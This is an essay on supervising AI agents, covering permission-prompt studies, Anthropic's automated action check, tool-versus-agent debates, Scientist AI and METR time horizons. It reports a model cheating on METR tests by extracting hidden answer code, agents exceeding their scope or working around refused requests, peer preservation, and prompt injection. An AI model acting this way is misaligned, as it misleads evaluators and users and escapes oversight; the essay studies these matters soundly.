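Measuring how well people review commands requires knowing which ones they should have refused. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's decision.

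Testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

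If either the tester or the check could have vetoed a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers were a weak backup because they refused only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not all of the misses, since testers already missed about five in six early on.

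Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers worked in a special environment where deleting a folder would have done them no harm, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Gusto, a payroll company that uses the check, found that it blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. Still, developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the check.

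Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

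People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

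Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, and participants should have refused about two in five. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also only needed to remember what the user had requested, while the testers had to understand what a command would do to a computer.

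Yan also tested two ways of reducing permission prompts. In one, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, so cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people more careful.

In the other, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and picked "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times out of three. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve every action.

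### Automated approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In this mode, the automated check replaces most prompts, but if it keeps blocking actions, the software goes back to asking the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan in later versions. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps, which would bring the change to people who don't write code.

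Speed was part of the reason. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, as Amdahl's law predicts. It says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

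Simon Willison thought the automated check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. "Confirmation fatigue is real," he wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). But he pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also worried less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

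Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of its 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. The attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so they covered less variety than 720 different scenarios would have. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any check of this kind could stop every such attack. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on a person or a machine recognising a bad command in time.

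These events closely fit Branwen's account of human oversight. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its answers before acting on them. Claude Code users approved nearly everything, and in the experiment people caught few of the commands that mattered. Branwen had expected the software that replaced human reviewers to be faster but possibly worse, whereas on Anthropic's test it caught more than people did.

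The order of events only partly fits Karnofsky's plan. Anthropic spent months testing before it changed the default, as the plan required, but by then many users had turned off their prompts without any trials showing that this was safe. Anthropic also asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a sensible question for a company whose customers already click through them, but it sets a much lower standard than the one Karnofsky proposed.

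### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people who approve commands without reading them do read the plans.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give a reviewer the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. Suppose a developer asks for a faster login page and the agent plans to replace the whole database. A written plan would make this obvious in one sentence. The first command might only create an empty folder, so a user asked to approve it would see nothing about the database.

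A plan is also much closer to the report that Karnofsky's tool would have given its user, while a permission prompt shows only one part of the proposed work. People seem to review finished work seriously too, since they rejected or abandoned nearly a third of the Copilot agent's pull requests in the sample described earlier. The idea that people can usefully review proposed work as a whole is therefore the part of the tool proposal that held up best.

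The 39% doesn't measure how well they do it, because rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers a different design, and Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands, not dangerous plans. A user can also approve a good plan and get something else. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to rule out an entire approach as well as a single action.

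In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant permission prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

Researchers in other fields have tested human review for longer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

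On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the pattern:

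| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This supports Branwen's claim that reviewers eventually do more harm than good as software improves. Showing people an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference, which weakens Karnofsky's hope that a tool's explanations would let users catch its mistakes. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few could have involved models as fluent as later ones.

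In most of these experiments, a person makes the final decision and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A permission prompt only lets the person veto an agent's actions, so they can't make a dangerous command more likely to run, as long as the automated check stays in place. They can still cause delays and refuse harmless commands.

AI usually helps doctors diagnose patients, but it is less clear that adding a doctor improves on the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult cases based on real patients. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they consulted a customised GPT-4 after answering, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, though its lead over the assisted doctors was small enough to be chance. The researchers also saw signs that when the AI received the doctor's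 answer along with the case, its supposedly independent diagnosis shifted towards that answer, which would make it a poor check on the doctor.

Sometimes a doctor's involvement loses part of what the AI finds. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks heart scans for a dangerously narrowed valve. The software identified all 100 severe cases, yet five cardiologists who used it did not diagnose the condition more often than without it. They did, however, work faster, agree with each other more and make better referrals for further tests. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

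*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* examines what happens when the AI is wrong, which neither of these studies shows. It gave doctors and medical students invented advice about photographs of eardrums, some of it deliberately incorrect. Their accuracy rose with correct advice and fell with incorrect advice. The most experienced doctors, who had the highest scores without help, also benefited from the good advice but were not misled by the bad advice.

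## Systems kept as tools

Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a forecast that competed with Branwen's in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he circulated in drafts between December 2016 and November 2018. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of limited programs, which he called comprehensive AI services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and nobody would need a single agent that could do everything.

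### General ability from limited programs

Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation program takes in a document, returns it in another language and stops. It might use superhuman knowledge of chemistry or history to choose the right word, but planning to affect anything beyond the document would not improve the translation. If developers reward both quality and efficiency, training pushes the program to use its computation only for translating.

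The collection as a whole would be general because some services would build new ones. Suppose a hospital needs software to schedule its operating theatres. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, others would propose a design, build it and test it, and another would monitor the finished product. No service would need a goal beyond its own job.

Drexler's first reason for expecting this is that AI research is a set of tasks, which people can automate one at a time. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any program rewriting itself. An agent that transforms itself would be harder to build, so by the time it arrived, AI services would already be able to do whatever it could.

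His second reason is that developers benefit from separating learning from use. A company can train its driving software on millions of miles from thousands of cars, then test and install a fixed version. A car that learned only from its own trips would have less data to learn from and be harder to test.

Drexler also answers the argument about speed. He agrees that competition pushes people to give software fast tactical decisions, such as trades. But a board choosing between two strategies loses little by taking a week, and has a lot to lose if the choice is bad. So he sees little pressure to give software strategic decisions.

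The economic argument for agents applies to passing results between services. People slow the work down when they carry each result to the next service, so there is a reason to have software do it. The connected services may then pursue an outcome that none of them pursues alone, as in Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive. Drexler argued that a system of many parts is structurally different from a single agent and need not maximise anything, but he also wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed more study.

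Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, raised the separate worry that malicious people could misuse obedient services. Drexler had already listed this danger, along with seductive or addictive services. He also warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, which describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025 well.

### Drexler's model and the agents of 2026

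Most agents in 2026 have the limits Drexler described. A coding agent receives one issue, opens a pull request and stops. A deep research run ends with a report within half an hour. The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so development and use are separate.

These limits come from the scaffold and the customer's budget, and customers can raise them. Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months. A service that runs for a week on a large budget still has an end point, but it has many more chances to pursue its goal in ways nobody expected.

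Drexler's expectation that focused systems would divide the work among themselves has proved less accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 has solved physics problems and controlled robot arms, and models like it also write software and fill in forms. In the rewrite of Bun, the agents that translated code and the agents that reviewed it were all Claude with different instructions. Small specialised models sometimes help. Jedi-7B found the buttons that o3 kept missing, but general models later beat the pair's score on their own.

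This affects Drexler's case for safety. A program trained only to translate has little chance to learn how to break into a server, whereas a general model has the same abilities whatever job it is given. Drexler argued that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task, which is true of translation. That is less reassuring when developers have trained a model on thousands of long tasks to get results by whatever route works. Such a model is able to do much besides its job, so keeping it to that job depends on its training, instructions and permissions.

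### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build a powerful AI that has no goals. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, which would help researchers and act as a guardrail against other people's agents. That June, he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames agents' misbehaviour on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people with goals, and after reinforcement learning the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Scientist AI would change both kinds of training.

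*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The first, contextualisation, separates what someone said from what is true. If a seller writes that a supplement cures migraines, the training data record that the seller made this claim. The system has to estimate separately whether the supplement works.

In the second stage, a predictor learns to assign probabilities to such statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting estimate and all the evidence. With invented numbers, suppose the starting estimate that the supplement works is 10%. Sellers praise 95% of the supplements that work and 90% of those that don't, so the seller's claim is weak evidence:

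(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

Trials give a positive result for 80% of supplements that work and 5% of those that don't, so a positive result would then raise the estimate to about 65% by the same calculation. A model trained to imitate text might repeat the seller's claim because many sellers make it.

A component called the Explainer generates statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the seller profits from each sale" or "the headaches would have passed anyway". The predictor estimates how likely each one is and combines them into its answer. Users can read these statements, as Karnofsky hoped they would read a tool's reasoning.

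The main safety rule is consequence invariance: training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The thumbs-up signal that made GPT-4o flatter people would break this rule. Choosing between two versions of the predictor by how events turned out after people used each one would also break it. Developers may record those events as data for a later training run, but only as facts for the predictor to explain.

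In the last stage, ordinary code decides whether to release an answer or carry out an action. It asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead (*p*₁) and if it does nothing (*p*₀), then calculates the difference in log-odds:

excess risk = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

If an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 2%, the excess is about 3.0. If it raises the chance only to 0.15%, the excess is about 0.4. With a threshold of 2, the code would block the first action and allow the second.

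### The safety argument and its gaps

Earlier researchers mostly planned to confine a finished oracle that might have goals. Bengio and colleagues instead argue that their training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals in the first place. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any one level of accuracy, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

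They expect *R* to be tiny because a harmful plan would need the predictor to underestimate danger many times, in a coordinated way. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects. Both expectations rest on arguments about how a network would probably develop, and nobody has measured either number. A single shared misconception could also make many safety judgements wrong at once. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or harms that need only one bad answer.

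The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished method for doing it. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which would never appear in the Explainer's output.

Agency can return when someone uses the predictor's answers to choose actions. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that in this design the scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. It could, for example, ask the predictor how likely each of 10,000 plans is to succeed and pick the best one that passes the harm check. If 100 of the plans are harmful and the check misses 1% of those, one harmful plan gets through. If that plan also has the highest chance of success, the scaffold will choose it. The search has then selected a plan the predictor got wrong, although causing harm is not the predictor's goal. Bostrom's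 worry about powerful search applies here to the code around the model, because that code runs the search.

Agency also returns when a prediction affects what it predicts. If the system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank may survive. Both forecasts would be accurate, as in the 2012 example of the patient whose prognosis kills him. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the scaffold, which would follow explicit criteria that people can audit, but then a person or some code is choosing a forecast partly for its effects.

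They reply that the goal would at least be visible. In current agents, much of the tendency to pursue outcomes lies somewhere in billions of weights, whereas in a system built around Scientist AI it would lie in code that engineers can read and change. That would be an improvement, but the result would be a more transparent agent, not evidence that people can do without agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent, and that their proof doesn't cover the safety of such agents. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation is now researching agentic extensions.

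### Scientist AI as a check on agents

LawZero's first planned use of Scientist AI avoids some of these problems because the system would only judge actions that another company's agent proposes. Anthropic's automated check already does this job with an ordinary language model. LawZero expects Scientist AI to judge more accurately and honestly, but has published no comparison.

Peer preservation is one reason to train a monitor differently from the agent it watches. *AI Safety* describes this as an AI breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, and suggests that models may pick it up by imitating human drives. A monitor trained like the agent might share the tendency. Training a monitor without having it imitate people might avoid this, though that also remains to be tested.

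By late 2026 LawZero had substantial funding but little evidence for its design. It began with $40 million from philanthropists. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and testing core components. In September LawZero (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD 300 million. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) described this as money already received. LawZero lists papers on the design and on related questions, such as whether existing language models can detect when someone disturbs their internal signals. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic account from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

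### Where people still use tools

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known specialised predictor. It predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part. Biologists use the predicted shape to choose their next experiment. AlphaFold can also help people check a protein like the one in Yudkowsky's 2012 example, and it does this by answering one question at a time.

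AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and it doesn't need to act because its users want the shapes themselves. It was trained on structures that laboratories had already worked out, so it didn't need to run experiments either. An agent can call AlphaFold thousands of times while designing a drug, but this doesn't give AlphaFold any goals.

Most people who use chatbots also want answers or text. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified messages from consumer accounts up to mid-2025. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked for work such as a draft or code, and 11% did neither. The requested work usually came back as text for the user to apply, so nearly all of this was tool use in Karnofsky's sense.

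The study predates the best agents, and counting messages understates how much agents do. If someone asks 99 questions that each take a minute to answer and gives an agent one job that takes two hours, the agent accounts for 1% of the requests but about 55% of the running time. But agent use was still uneven in early 2026. Software engineering accounted for about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February data, although it employs a small share of the workforce.

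In other fields the law limits decisions made by software alone. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or another qualified professional make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, though software can still recommend a refusal.

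Such laws have to deal with people who approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Displaying an answer can therefore count as making a decision under European law, depending on how people use the answer.

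### Proposals to favour tools by law

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to steer the whole industry towards tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines tool AI more loosely than Karnofsky did. The systems he wants to prevent combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can still be a tool, so a self-driving car would qualify even though it acts autonomously.

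His plan begins with limits on computation, both for training a model and for running it. These are easier to enforce than limits on software because very few companies make the necessary equipment. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre proposes that the chips themselves should enforce the rules:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away.
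- A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of the cluster.
- A chip could run for a licensed amount of computation and then stop until its owner obtains a new licence.

Aguirre admits that a limit would become less effective as methods improve. He cites evidence that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that just exceeded the limit would need about a sixteenth as much computation three years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and so control smaller and smaller clusters. He also expects objections about privacy, and thinks at least the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence before an agreement could work.

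A limit on computation restricts how capable a model is, but doesn't make it a tool. A scaffold as short as BabyAGI can turn a model within the limit into an agent, and the scaffold uses far too little computation for any chip to detect. To keep permitted models as tools, regulators would have to control what people connect them to, even when anyone can download the models.

Aguirre's second measure, liability, comes closer to this. Companies would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Systems that lack one of the properties, or have it under reliable control, would face the ordinary rules. Suppose an agent saves a company $30 per job but causes $20,000 of damage in one job out of 1,000, an average of $20 per job. If victims usually recover a tenth of their losses, the company gains $28 per job. If it has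 to pay for all the damage, it gains $10 per job, and it would lose $10 per job if the agent failed twice as often. Liability would therefore discourage unreliable agents first, and the pressure would ease as agents improved.

Aguirre thinks the industry could adapt to this. The website for his essay, Keep The Future Human, predicts that companies would focus on improving and specialising smaller systems. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute interviewed him about a newer series of essays, which adds outside guardrails and limits on access. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from the same spring, is less restrictive than a general preference for tools. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. It would also require off-switches and independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may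 be hard to control. Ordinary coding agents could continue under all of these rules.

### Brakes or counterexamples

The laws on credit and insurance don't contradict Branwen, who said regulation could slow or stop agents. Aguirre's plan would restrict agents much more. It also makes sense only if the pressure towards agents is real, since otherwise companies would not need treaties and locked chips to hold them back. Karnofsky also wanted security measures against reckless developers in a race for power, but he expected most developers to be cautious without them. Scientist AI is not yet evidence for either side, because no customer has been able to choose it over an agent.

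AlphaFold and everyday questions to chatbots are real exceptions to the forecast. Tools have lasted in these uses because the answer is all the user wants. The constraints described in the 2016 essay don't explain it, since no law stops people from giving these tasks to agents, and a wrong answer about a recipe does little harm. These cases refute the broad forecast that agents will replace tools everywhere, but not the narrower one about tasks where the answer is only a step towards something else.

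The flight search tests that version better, because the list of flights matters only to someone who plans to travel. Programmers have already faced a similar choice between advice and finished work, and Cursor's agent overtook its completion tool.

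## Whether agents came sooner or later than the debate implied

Karnofsky and Branwen disagreed about whether agents would displace tools, but neither predicted when. The only timeline in Karnofsky's essay was the Singularity Institute's estimate that general AI was 20 to 100 years away, which means between 2032 and 2112.

Both arguments imply an order of events. Karnofsky's would fail if people gave a general system control of a computer almost at once, without trials. Branwen's is consistent with a delay of any length, as long as agents remain much worse than tools during that time.

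### Three intervals after ChatGPT

Auto-GPT came out on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Auto-GPT failed at most jobs, so this interval shows only how soon people tried to build agents. Most of the delay was a wait for a better model, since GPT-4 had come out only about two weeks before Auto-GPT.

It takes some judgement to say when agents became useful for paid work. In programming the best candidate is October 2025, about 35 months after ChatGPT. Cursor's agent had 0.4 times as many users as its completion tool in March 2025 and twice as many a year later. If that ratio grew at a steady percentage rate, it reached 1 after

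12 × ln(2.5) / ln(5) ≈ 6.8 months

which falls in October. Customers' choices between the two are better evidence of usefulness than a launch or a test score. February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, seems too early (27 months), because the experienced developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI. March 2026 (40 months) is the latest reasonable date, since agents were clearly ahead by then.

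This interval hasn't ended in office work. The best agents of late 2026 still failed more than half of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

On 14 August 2026, more than 44 months after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic switched new Claude Code sessions on several plans to automated approval, which let Claude Code act unattended by default. Other products, such as the browser Comet, had already acted unattended, but Claude Code can change files on the user's own computer and had originally asked before every change.

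### How METR measures the length of a task

When agents became useful depends on how capable they were, and the best-known measure of their capability is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

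METR estimates a horizon in four steps:

1. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task and scores the results automatically.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which normally counts as failure.
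4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies values from METR's data, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, and the model should then complete a one-hour task about 91% of the time.

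A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From three and a half minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
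|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

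The first three rows are based on the larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's figure. The other rows also include METR's March correction, which lowered Opus 4.6's figure from about 14.5 hours to 12.

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 300-fold in 37 months, doubling every four and a half months. METR's fit to all the models it has measured since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days. The original paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

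METR gave Mythos Preview's result as "at least" 16 hours because it had almost no harder tasks to test the model on. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

The next measurement was also unreliable, this time because the model cheated. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

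*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November, which included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is close to the earlier trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every 129 days from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, it would have reached about 39 hours by September.

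### How far to trust the hours

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the length of the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found an error in the other direction. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

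Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the short end of the two-to-30-minute range, so much of the leap between 2023 and early 2025 required less improvement than it appears to, and the growth since then is more impressive.

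The 80% horizon can also grow at a different rate from the 50% horizon. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by only 1.4, from 49 minutes to 70. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, suspected a slowdown that didn't show in the headline 50% figure. The pattern reversed with Mythos Preview, when the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2.7. Noise is the simplest explanation for both changes.

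These figures all concern self-contained technical tasks with clear criteria for success. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, notes in a list of its limits (METR, 2026) that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Those horizons have lengthened since, and Claude Fable 5.1's score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests one of very roughly an hour, still a small fraction of a working week.

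Work inside AI companies is messier too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Naam's ratios imply that, at 80% success, the models handled tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like Mythos Preview's, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than half, but not by a factor of 33. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects missing context, vague instructions and results that are hard to check.

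The models did badly on the tests of judgement in METR's November results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can therefore be ready to take over a week of programming but still be a poor choice for deciding what to program.

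### Scoring the dated forecasts

Kokotajlo made the clearest forecast about agents. In April 2023, he said he would count himself wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning while in use, unless an agreement to slow down explained this. Coding agents were taking long series of actions by 2025, more than two years before his deadline, so he was right. The forecast was fairly safe, because either ability would have made it correct. Most agents' weights still don't change while they work.

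He took a much larger risk with *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in April 2025, which set milestones by month. The first milestones for agents came late. The scenario had the best models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but they had reached about 75%. They passed 85% between February and June 2026. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter observed that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The best published figure for a model released by then was GPT-5.2's 66 minutes.

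The scenario did better on the consequences of agents. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, a model by Kokotajlo, a co-author of the update, had given this less than a 4% chance. The calculation relies on METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

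In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents might "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" that year. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave this prediction four points out of ten. Agents joined the workforce in programming, but few companies could point to a material change in their output in 2025. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Altman later expected agents to progress from tasks of several hours to tasks of several days in 2026. Agents made that progress on METR's software tasks.

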